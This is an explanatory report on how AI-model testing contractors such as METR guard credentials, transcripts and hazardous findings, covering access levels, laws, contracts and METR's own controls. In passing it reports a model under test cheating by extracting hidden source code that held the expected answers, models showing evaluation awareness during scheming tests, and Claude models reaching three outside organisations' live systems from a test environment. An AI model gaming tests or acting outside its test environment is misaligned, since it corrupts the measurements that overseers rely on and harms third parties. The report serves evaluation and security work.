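# Information security and the handling of hazardous findings by AI model testing contractors

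## What testing contractors are given and what they produce

A testing contractor is an outside firm or nonprofit that tests an AI model under an agreement with the model's developer, the company that builds the model and grants access to it. Some contractors charge for the work and others do it unpaid. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models extensively, but they also use contractors, partly to catch what their own staff overlook and partly because governments and customers put more trust in results that the developer did not produce alone. Contractors look mainly for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people running it. They do much of this testing on pre-release models, which the public cannot yet use and which may still be in training.

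The arrangement gives sensitive material to organisations far smaller than the developers. METR is one of the best-known contractors, and its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), which includes an outside auditor's opinion on its security, lists about 30 staff. Such a contractor may hold the credentials to a model that nobody can buy and, if its tests go well, a written record of the most harmful things the model can do. A hazardous finding is a test result or model output that could help someone cause serious harm if it leaked.

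### The kinds of contractor

METR is a nonprofit that tests models' autonomy, meaning how long and difficult a piece of computer work they can finish without human help. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a great deal of free model access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its partnership evaluations, which began with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and had reached Claude Opus 5.5 by September 2026.

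Apollo Research looks for deception in AI models. Its speciality is scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. Forkast reported that when Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples.

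*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cyber testing company Irregular, describes a suite that tests the model on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

One example in biology is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests how much models can help with laboratory work on viruses. The capabilities such tests look for are no longer remote. Anthropic judged that its Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

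Contractors with these different specialities hold very different kinds of information. A leaked autonomy score would interest a competitor or an investor, whereas a leaked cyber result may be a working exploit for software that other people depend on.

### Access levels

A contractor's access level is how much of a model the contractor can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

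With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The tester may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on data the tester chooses). Grey-box access gives better estimates from fewer samples, but it also exposes more, because a tester can work out parts of a model's size and architecture from the log-probabilities. White-box access gives the tester the full internal calculations and, in the RUSI study's definition, the model weights, which are the learned numbers that anyone can use to run a copy of the model.

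A developer can allow white-box testing without giving the contractor the model's weights, by running the contractor's tools on its own servers and sending back the results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside tester had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

The boundaries between the levels are loose. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at the lowest level, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the same scheme, place both at the middle one. A bigger problem for security is that the levels rank how much a tester can see, which is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the tester's login. The lowest level, black-box access, can carry the greatest potential for misuse because, as Charnock and colleagues define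 it, it already includes "helpful-only" models, which were never trained to decline harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters around a model. A helpful-only model and a model with its filters off are both reduced-safeguard models, meaning models supplied for testing with some or all of their protections against misuse removed.

### Why testers need more than a customer gets

A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack even though it is able to plan one. The refusal shows the tester that the safeguards held against that prompt, but not what a user who bypassed them would obtain. The safeguards also disappear if someone steals the weights, so an older forum post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, urged developers to share versions with evaluators that have no filters or harmlessness training. Access to the model's chain of thought also helps testers judge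 its abilities, because it can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to try.

Pre-release access lets a developer respond to a dangerous finding by delaying the launch or adding protections before the public has the capability. It also lets testers avoid the commercial product's filters and usage limits, which interfere with measurement. Some of the models that matter most may be in use only inside the developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

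A contractor's access is more dangerous than a customer's because it may come without the safeguards placed on the released product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers, which are separate programs that make it much harder to extract harmful help, and monitoring of every session in which the released model uses tools. Anthropic split one model into two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who steals a contractor's credentials might get a version that the developer decided not to sell, whereas an ordinary customer's credentials would give them only free use of a product already on sale.

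### One engagement, from agreement to deletion

METR's work on OpenAI's models shows the sequence in some detail.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the contracts between developers and testing contractors as bespoke, with terms that the public rarely sees, and notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Before running any tests, a contractor already knows that a model exists and roughly when it will be released. This knowledge can be worth money, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have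 inside knowledge.

Next the developer grants access, usually through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model over the internet. Anyone who holds an API key, a secret string that works much like a password, can use the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a setup guide for outside assessors. It also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents of misbehaviour it had seen in its own use of the model.

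The contractor then prepares the test environment, the computers and simulated networks in which the model will work. METR's environment has evaluation runners that carry out the tasks in sandboxed workspaces, a proxy that relays requests to the developers' models, stores for logs, and a web viewer for reading transcripts. For each non-public model, METR picks an animal codename and makes a separate copy of its own code that only the people on that evaluation can open. With API access, the model runs on the developer's servers, while the commands it issues run on the contractor's.

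When the model runs, the contractor has to keep full transcripts and not just scores, as Sol's results show. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup; in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither number robust, but a tester with only the final answers could not have told which successes came from cheating.

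Contractors send their results to the developer first. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. That was more time than testers usually get. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Short testing periods presumably also leave less time to check that the test environment is secure.

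The public summary that follows is less detailed than what the developer saw. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review concerned confidentiality, and it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. Irregular, by contrast, withheld details because some of the flaws that Astra found may still be present in working systems. It published only general descriptions while it disclosed the flaws to the parties concerned.

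Finally, the contractor's access should end. The developer can cancel the API key, and Charnock and colleagues point to other industries in which auditors receive temporary accounts that disable themselves. Hurel and colleagues treat access that outlasts its authorised period as a separate risk category. Deletion is less clear-cut. METR's audited controls include purging a partner's confidential data when the partner leaves, and the audit report mentions short retention among the methods METR has used for sensitive material. But OpenAI has returned for repeated evaluations since 2023, so a rule triggered by a partner's departure does little to remove the data from any single test, and a purge can't remove what staff remember.

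### What accumulates, and who would want it

Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups, criminals, competitors and insiders as the likely actors. Matching them to particular items takes some judgement.

| Stage | What the contractor holds | Who could use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The model's existence, its developer, the release date | Competitors timing their own launches; traders |
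| Access | API keys to pre-release or reduced-safeguard models | Criminals and state hackers seeking help that the public model refuses; competitors training an imitation on its answers |
| Access | Details of architecture, training and internal incidents | Competitors and states trying to reproduce the methods |
| Access | Knowledge of safeguards, such as filter thresholds and known weak points | Anyone trying to misuse the public model |
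| Test run | Hidden reasoning | Competitors training an imitation; attackers studying how the model handles refusals |
| Test run | Transcripts of harmful outputs | People attempting the harm described, who then need no access to the model |
| Test run, at deeper access levels | Fine-tuning data and records of what defeated the safeguards | People trying to remove or evade protections on other models |
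| Results | Capability scores | Competitors and investors |
| Results | Unpatched flaws in other companies' software | Criminals and states, until the maker fixes them |

The developer can revoke the API keys but nothing else that a contractor receives or produces. Nearly all of the rest is text, which stays useful to anyone who has a copy.

### Three separate harms

A leaked model or credential lets an outsider use a model. METR (2026) believes the attackers who probed its systems in May 2026 may have been seeking access to frontier models. The severity of a leak depends on what is taken. A developer can revoke a stolen key once someone notices the theft, and can monitor the traffic until then. Stolen weights run on the thief's own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use or recall them. Meta faced this problem in 2023 after its LLaMA model, which had been shared with approved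 researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network.

When a finding leaks, an outsider gets the answer without needing the model, so cancelling credentials doesn't help. A software flaw is worth little after the maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair, but instructions for a biological weapon don't lose their value in this way. That is a reason to treat the two kinds of record differently, even if the same firm produces both.

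The remaining harm does not require theft. A model under test may act on systems outside the test environment, and preventing this is called containment. Hurel and colleagues focus mostly on what people do, deliberately or by accident, rather than on misbehaving models. The two are hard to separate in cyber testing, because the tester has lifted the safeguards and instructed the model to break into something. If the environment has an open route to the internet, a model following its instructions can attack a real company that had no part in the test. There was such a route in tests where Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations, after what The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

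## What laws, codes and contracts require of contractors

The AI laws passed so far in Europe and the United States place their duties on developers. A testing contractor that handles an API key carelessly will usually have broken its contract with the developer, but it may not have broken any law. Some general laws, including those on trade secrets and exports, bind contractors directly. Most of these punish people for taking or passing on protected information but do not set a standard for guarding it.

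| Instrument | Party bound | Duty relevant to testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model and protect it against cyber threats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Use qualified outside evaluators; secure unreleased weights | None of its own |
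| California SB 53 | Large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Hire an outside auditor | None |
| US trade-secret law | Anyone, including contractors | Do not take, disclose or use secrets improperly | Damages; prison for deliberate theft |
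| US export controls | Anyone, including contractors | Do not release controlled technology to foreigners without a required licence | 20 years in prison and $1 million per wilful violation |
| EU data protection law | Anyone handling personal data within its scope | Keep the data secure | For security failures, 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
| Testing agreement | The contractor and the developer | Whatever they have agreed | Damages; loss of access |

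### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the developers of the most capable models on the European market. It imposes no duty on the firms that test those models. Article 78, on confidentiality, extends to anyone "involved in the application" of the Act. That would presumably include outside experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model, but it is less clear whether it includes a contractor hired by a developer.

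The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter, along with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter's duties.

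Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already found safe. They must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned and "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". An evaluator that needs commercially confidential information must also have agreed to protect it. The developer makes this commitment, so if a contractor's security were poor, the Commission's AI Office would have to take it up with the developer.

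How much security is "appropriate" remains open. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on access levels, raise the same problem about the Code's requirement for appropriate access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. For developers' own security, the Code refers to a RAND report on securing model weights as relevant guidance, but the qualification criteria for evaluators include no such reference.

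A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and accounts for the added uncertainty. Judging contractors' security strictly could therefore leave a model with no outside test.

The Code is much more specific about protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. Signatories keep a register of every device and location where weights are stored, encrypt the stored copies, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights or the systems that control access to them. A contractor who sends prompts through an API cannot read or alter the weights or those systems, so the background check rule would not cover most testers, even those using a model with reduced safeguards.

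Signatories also have to check at least every six months who is authorised to access unreleased weights through an interface. Testing engagements often last only days or weeks, so if this rule covers testers' API accounts, a forgotten account could stay open through the model's launch and several months of public use before anyone had to review it.

None of these specific measures concerns test transcripts and results. Only the phrase about appropriate protocols might cover a contractor's file of harmful outputs.

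One protection for evaluators may make a stolen credential harder to notice. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, developers may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This helps keep the test independent, but the developer could use those records to spot a thief using the evaluator's key. The parties can agree in advance that the developer may log the traffic for security purposes only.

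### State laws in the United States

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin described it as the country's first safety law for frontier AI in its summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers that train very large models and have revenues above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

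Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists ten topics the framework must cover. One is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Another is cybersecurity to stop "internal or external parties" from modifying or transferring unreleased weights without authorisation. A developer can cover both adequately without mentioning how securely its testers work.

Developers' existing frameworks commit them to little on outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible". Because these commitments are so loosely worded, a legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks adds little.

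The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also focus on developers. Legislators wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Giving a dangerous model to a contractor with weak security might count as a lapse in that care, but a legislative finding does not create a duty by itself. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover developers' own employees who work on safety risks, but not a contractor's staff.

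New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators, and the amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties also fall on large developers, and it sets no separate security standard for the firms that test their models.

Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. Developers must therefore give outsiders access to sensitive records, which makes the auditor's own security more important than when developers could choose whether to let anyone in.

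### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump called the two-page document morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

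Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls that the companies agreed to. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too. Finally, an independent committee of the board oversees all three layers and receives the auditors' reports.

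The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

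The accord's reported wording contains no terms on the auditors' own security, including vetting their staff, storing what they collect or reporting a theft from them. The closest provision, in the first layer, commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A developer could read this as including a contractor's tests, since the model is still the developer's own, but the provision covers training and deployment and does not mention outside test environments.

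The timetable may make this gap worse. Companies without an auditor had four weeks from the meeting to find one, which is little time to examine a firm's security, and the auditor may arrive a month before the minimum standards exist. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable because the accord names no body to approve or inspect the auditors.

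### General laws that bind contractors directly

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses its trade secrets. It would clearly cover a contractor that passed a developer's training methods to a rival. If a hacker stole those methods from the contractor, the contractor would not obviously have misappropriated them, and the developer would more likely sue for breach of contract.

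The act still affects how developers treat testers, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that shared its methods without a confidentiality agreement could lose legal protection for them. The act also gives individuals immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

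The act can apply to a foreign tester's conduct abroad if some step in the misappropriation took place in the United States, and the EU and the UK have comparable civil rules. Enforcement is harder, because a judgment from a Californian court may be of limited use against a small firm with all its assets elsewhere. This is one reason commercial contracts name the governing law and the court or arbitrator in advance.

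Export controls bind a contractor regardless of its contract. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). An American developer therefore has to consider these rules when it works with a London firm such as Apollo Research, as does an American contractor when it assigns foreign staff to a project.

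Whether a test result needs a licence depends on its technical content, its destination and who receives it. Published information is generally exempt, so the controls would not cover a transcript in which a model repeats a textbook, but they might cover detailed, unpublished help with producing a controlled pathogen. Testers cannot know before a test what the model will produce, so they cannot know in advance which of their colleagues may lawfully read it. The rules on hacking tools are easier to work with because they contain exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them.

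In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export control list. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

Two other kinds of law apply to some engagements. If a contractor reads real users' conversations, European data protection law may require it to keep them secure, which is one of the few security duties that statute places directly on contractors. Anti-hacking laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit intentional access to computers without authorisation. A developer can authorise a tester to attack the developer's own systems but not anyone else's. Because the American offence requires intent, a prosecutor would have difficulty bringing a case over a model that accidentally got out of its test environment and into another company's systems. That company might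 have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence.

### What is known of the contracts

Everything else depends on the contract between developer and contractor, and outsiders know about these contracts mostly from remarks in contractors' own reports. The security standard a developer requires, how long a contractor may keep transcripts, the limit on its liability and the insurance it must carry are not generally public. There is also no common, published list of the security requirements developers set for testers.

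Some material for a standard contract exists. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a published set of minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access for the evaluator to do the task. They also suggest borrowing from cybersecurity, where a client and a tester sign an engagement letter and agree rules of engagement before testing begins. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

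The later paper by Charnock and colleagues contains a fuller proposal, which covers embedded assessments. In these, outside evaluators have access like that of the developer's employees and usually work in its offices. Many of the proposed terms would also suit remote testing.

### Confidentiality and permitted use

A confidentiality clause normally covers the model's existence, its release date and whatever the developer reveals about how it works. The clause is harder to apply to what evaluators learn, because they can obey a ban on copying documents and still remember which training method worked. Contractors often test for several developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one developer to another.

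A court can also override the confidentiality clause. Incident reports and board minutes may become open to compelled disclosure once a developer has shared them, which gives developers a reason to share less. The embedded-assessment proposal would have the evaluator notify the developer of any demand for disclosure, where the law allows, and seek a protective order or confidential treatment. It would also keep the clause from overriding any whistleblowing rights evaluators have.

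The permitted-use clause has to let contractors make requests that a developer forbids its ordinary customers to make, such as asking for help with a weapon, but only for testing. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. Technical limits do little to prevent such misuse, because a harmful request and a legitimate test can look identical. The contract mainly gives the developer grounds to cut off access and sue afterwards.

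Scope also causes disputes when evaluators find something unexpected and need access that nobody planned for. Charnock and colleagues propose a set procedure for requesting it, but acknowledge that granting requests too quickly could expose sensitive systems before safeguards are ready. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's internal agents. The plan was for two days on site, but the work took six days after OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the evaluators could clarify questions and address limitations in their draft.

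### Security standard, retention and audit rights

The proposal lists many possible security terms, including developer-managed devices, two-factor authentication, time-limited sessions, staff vetting, activity logs, and procedures for responding to incidents and revoking access. It also lists least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The paper leaves the choice of terms to the parties. It sets no minimum for a contractor with API access to a reduced-safeguard model, for example, although that case most needs one.

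Charnock and colleagues also explain why evaluators might resist some of these terms. Vetting and escorts add cost and delay, and a developer that controls an evaluator's notes can influence the conclusions. The concern about influence is strongest for notes and records, and much weaker for measures such as two-factor authentication, which protect the developer's material without giving it any say over the findings.

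Retention clauses set how long a contractor may keep material and how it must destroy it. Contractors have good reasons to keep some material after a test, although deleting everything would be the simplest rule for security. Without transcripts, a contractor cannot defend a disputed finding or compare the next model with the last. Regulators may want records too. Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a developer has to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office later asks. Somebody therefore has to hold the transcripts after the test, and the contract should specify who. The embedded-assessment proposal includes the option of escrow, in which a third party holds the evaluator's notes. This would keep the notes out of the developer's control but create another place from which someone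 could steal them.

Audit rights, which let a developer check that a contractor does what it promised, are common in supplier contracts but suit testing contractors badly. A contractor that works for both OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily let one of them inspect systems that hold the other's secrets. It may also fear that a developer unhappy with a finding will use a security audit to retaliate. A SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines an organisation's security controls, avoids much of this because the contractor can show the same report to every client. But the report does not show whether the contractor followed terms specific to its agreement with one developer, such as deleting a particular set of transcripts.

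### Liability

A developer could in principle make the contractor pay for any loss from a leak. But a nonprofit as small as METR could pay little beyond its insurance and reserves, and the loss from a stolen model or a leaked weapons protocol could be many times larger. Unlimited liability might also drive small contractors out of the work. A cap set at what a contractor can pay would leave the developer with most of the risk and a strong reason to check the contractor's security beforehand.

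Insurance could cover part of the difference, but it is unsettled whether policies will cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude those risks.

The agreement also does not bind people outside it. If a model under test damages another company's systems, that company can sue the contractor, the developer or both, whatever the two have agreed about fault. Their agreement can only decide which of them reimburses the other. Such reimbursement terms are not public, though they are among those outsiders would most like to see after the containment failures of 2026.

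### Publication review and protection for testers

Developers usually review a contractor's report before publication. They can catch a trade secret or a hazardous finding that the contractor missed, but they can also suppress criticism. OpenAI could have used its right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol for either purpose.

The embedded-assessment proposal would narrow that right. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. This seems the better rule, because readers would learn that something important was missing without learning what it was. But it depends on the evaluator recognising hazardous material, since a developer with only a narrow right to redact has less power to remove what the evaluator misses.

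Under the Code, a signatory cannot delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The limit appears in a measure on monitoring models already on the market, so a contractor testing a pre-release model cannot safely assume that it applies.

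The same measure of the Code also protects good-faith testing. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators for their tests or publications if the evaluators meet certain conditions. Evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability or use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. They must not use their findings as threats, and they must follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. If they come across users' confidential data, they may collect only what is necessary and must delete it as soon as the law permits. Several of these conditions depend on intent, so a contractor whose test environment leaked through carelessness could still claim protection from retaliation.

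Brundage and colleagues would make such safe harbours conditional on the auditor following established best practices, and they warn against creating a liability gap. Under that condition, a testing contractor that ignored basic security could lose its protection. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose to protect only work within the agreed scope and methods, but admit that the boundaries are hard to draw. Even a well-drafted clause waives only the developer's own claims, so a prosecutor could still bring charges and a third party could still sue.

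## Access controls and staff vetting in published policies and audits

Because testing agreements are private, outsiders must judge a contractor's security mainly from what the contractor publishes. METR has published more about its security than Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. It described its controls in February 2026, released an auditor's report on its controls as of August 2025, and wrote an update in August 2026 after two security incidents. Apart from the auditor's opinion, these are METR's own accounts of how its systems are supposed to work.

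### One request to a pre-release model

When METR evaluates a model that is not yet public, only staff assigned to that evaluation may generate or read the model's answers. Their requests to the model must also pass several other controls that METR describes.

METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard in which a hardware key, or a chip built into a device, proves who the user is with a cryptographic signature. The signature works only on the genuine website, so an attacker can't reuse anything captured by a fake login page. Passwords stolen from other websites don't work either. FIDO2 offers little protection once an attacker controls a computer on which a researcher has already logged in.

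Most services also accept logins only from devices that METR has approved in advance. An attacker who obtained a researcher's login would still need one of those devices, and researchers cannot read transcripts on a poorly maintained home laptop. METR manages its computers centrally, updates them automatically and lets only listed applications run. Staff must use a separate browser profile for METR's systems, with only permitted extensions, because a malicious extension could read whatever appears on the page.

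The evaluation servers sit on a private network, which the researcher reaches through a VPN, an encrypted link that admits only people who have logged in. A stranger who learns of a flaw in METR's internal software therefore cannot reach the software to exploit it. The VPN does not protect systems that METR deliberately puts on the open internet, such as the website where it publishes transcripts.

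Inside the network, the request goes to METR's proxy, which checks a token to confirm that this user may use this model. It would refuse a colleague who is on the network but works on another project. Because the proxy checks every request, METR can withdraw someone's access during a test. A proxy can also hold the developer's API key, so researchers do not need copies on their own machines.

The developer's servers send back an answer, and METR's platform stores the transcript. Researchers can open only the transcripts of models they have permission to use. Without this limit, an attacker who took over one account could read the results of every evaluation METR had run, even those for models whose keys the developer had long since cancelled.

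None of these controls stops an authorised researcher who decides to misuse the model, so METR relies on monitoring for that risk. It collects logs from most of its platforms in one place and uses automated rules to detect hijacked accounts, unauthorised access to data and odd behaviour on staff computers. The system can prompt a person to confirm a new login, and it escalates alerts that remain unresolved after 12 hours. That deadline is reasonable for a small team, but a thief with a working key could send many requests in that time.

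METR's login, network and proxy protect only requests that go through METR. Unless the developer limits where its API key works, a thief who has the key can bypass all three. Keys that staff keep outside METR's systems are therefore the obvious weak spot, and thieves stole one from a researcher's personal cloud server in March 2026. METR has since expanded its rules on keeping credentials or data on other people's equipment, made credentials expire sooner and set up monitoring for unusual key use.

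### Four categories of data

The number of these controls that apply depends on what the researcher is handling. In August 2026, METR published the four categories it uses, ordered from least to most sensitive.

| Category | Information | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Released transcripts and results | None |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models | Keys to public models |
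| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden chain of thought | Keys to non-public models, to hidden chain of thought, or to models without their production safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Architecture, training processes, release dates, developers' internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind information barriers, which are rules or technical limits that keep sensitive material from staff not working on it. It tries to make categories 1 and 2 easy to use. Much of METR's research involves only public models, and if that work carried the same restrictions, researchers would have a strong incentive to bypass them.

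METR acknowledges that the scheme is simplified and that finer distinctions are becoming more important. A public model stays in category 2 if its developer agrees not to retain METR's prompts, but moves to category 3 if the developer switches off its safeguards.

METR's categories depend mostly on whose secret the information is, and much less on how much harm it could do. A release date is in the top category because a developer would be upset to see it leak. A transcript in which a public model gives dangerous help would fall into category 2 because the model is public, so the information barriers would not cover the transcript. Hazardous findings have no category of their own. This may cause METR few problems, because it mainly tests autonomy, but a contractor that tests biological or cyber capabilities could not safely copy the scheme unchanged.

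Any such scheme also depends on staff or software putting each item in the right place. METR discovered in May 2026 that some category 3 data had ended up in a database meant only for category 2.

### Confidentiality in conversation

METR's confidentiality policy deals largely with the risk that a researcher says too much, for example at a conference, which technical controls do little to prevent. The policy uses a separate scale of six levels, from public to internally siloed, which applies to funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as to models. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know what a non-public model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it.

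METR puts the level at the start of Slack channel and document names, so staff do not have to remember it. Staff must explicitly mark a document for sharing before they can share it outside the organisation. METR manages channel membership centrally.

METR gives non-public models animal codenames and uses the same names for the companies behind them. If a model's codename is "playful-panda", staff talk about the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company that is. Using the codename every time is easier than judging who might overhear. METR also makes a separate copy of its code for each evaluation, because core staff can normally read the code that analyses results, and an engineer who adapted it for a new model could easily reveal something about that model in the changes.

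New METR staff have one-to-one training in which a colleague plays an outsider and asks them awkward questions. This helps because some harmless-sounding answers give information away. If a researcher readily says that METR has no access to one company's new model but declines to comment on another's, the listener can guess that METR has access to the second. METR warns staff about this and about more mundane slips, such as naming a developer in a calendar event that then appears on the screen outside a meeting room.

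METR's policy also covers opinions. Staff may say that METR found one model better than another at general autonomy tasks, or that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no company has a model close to doing a particular task, because a listener would reasonably assume that the speaker had seen companies' unreleased models.

METR logs mistakes and near misses and reviews what happened. It also praises staff who handle confidential matters carefully. This should make people more willing to report their own mistakes, and METR cannot warn a developer about a leak it doesn't know about. The log is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often mistakes happen or how serious they are.

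A codename helps against an eavesdropper but much less against someone who has the transcripts, because the model's answers may make it obvious who built it.

### What the SOC 2 report covers

Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, Florida, examined some of METR's controls as they stood on 1 August 2025. It found that METR had described its system fairly and had designed suitable controls. The firm's opinion, signed on 16 December 2025, appears in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*.

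SOC 2 reports use five groups of criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. METR's report covers only security. Keeping developers' secrets is a large part of what METR promises them, but the auditor did not assess METR against the confidentiality criteria. Some of the security criteria do concern confidential data.

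The report lists several deadlines:

- METR reviews who has access to its systems every quarter.
- It removes a leaver's access within three days.
- It installs critical security patches within three days of identifying them, and other patches within seven.
- New employees complete security training within 30 days of hire, and repeat it at least once a year.

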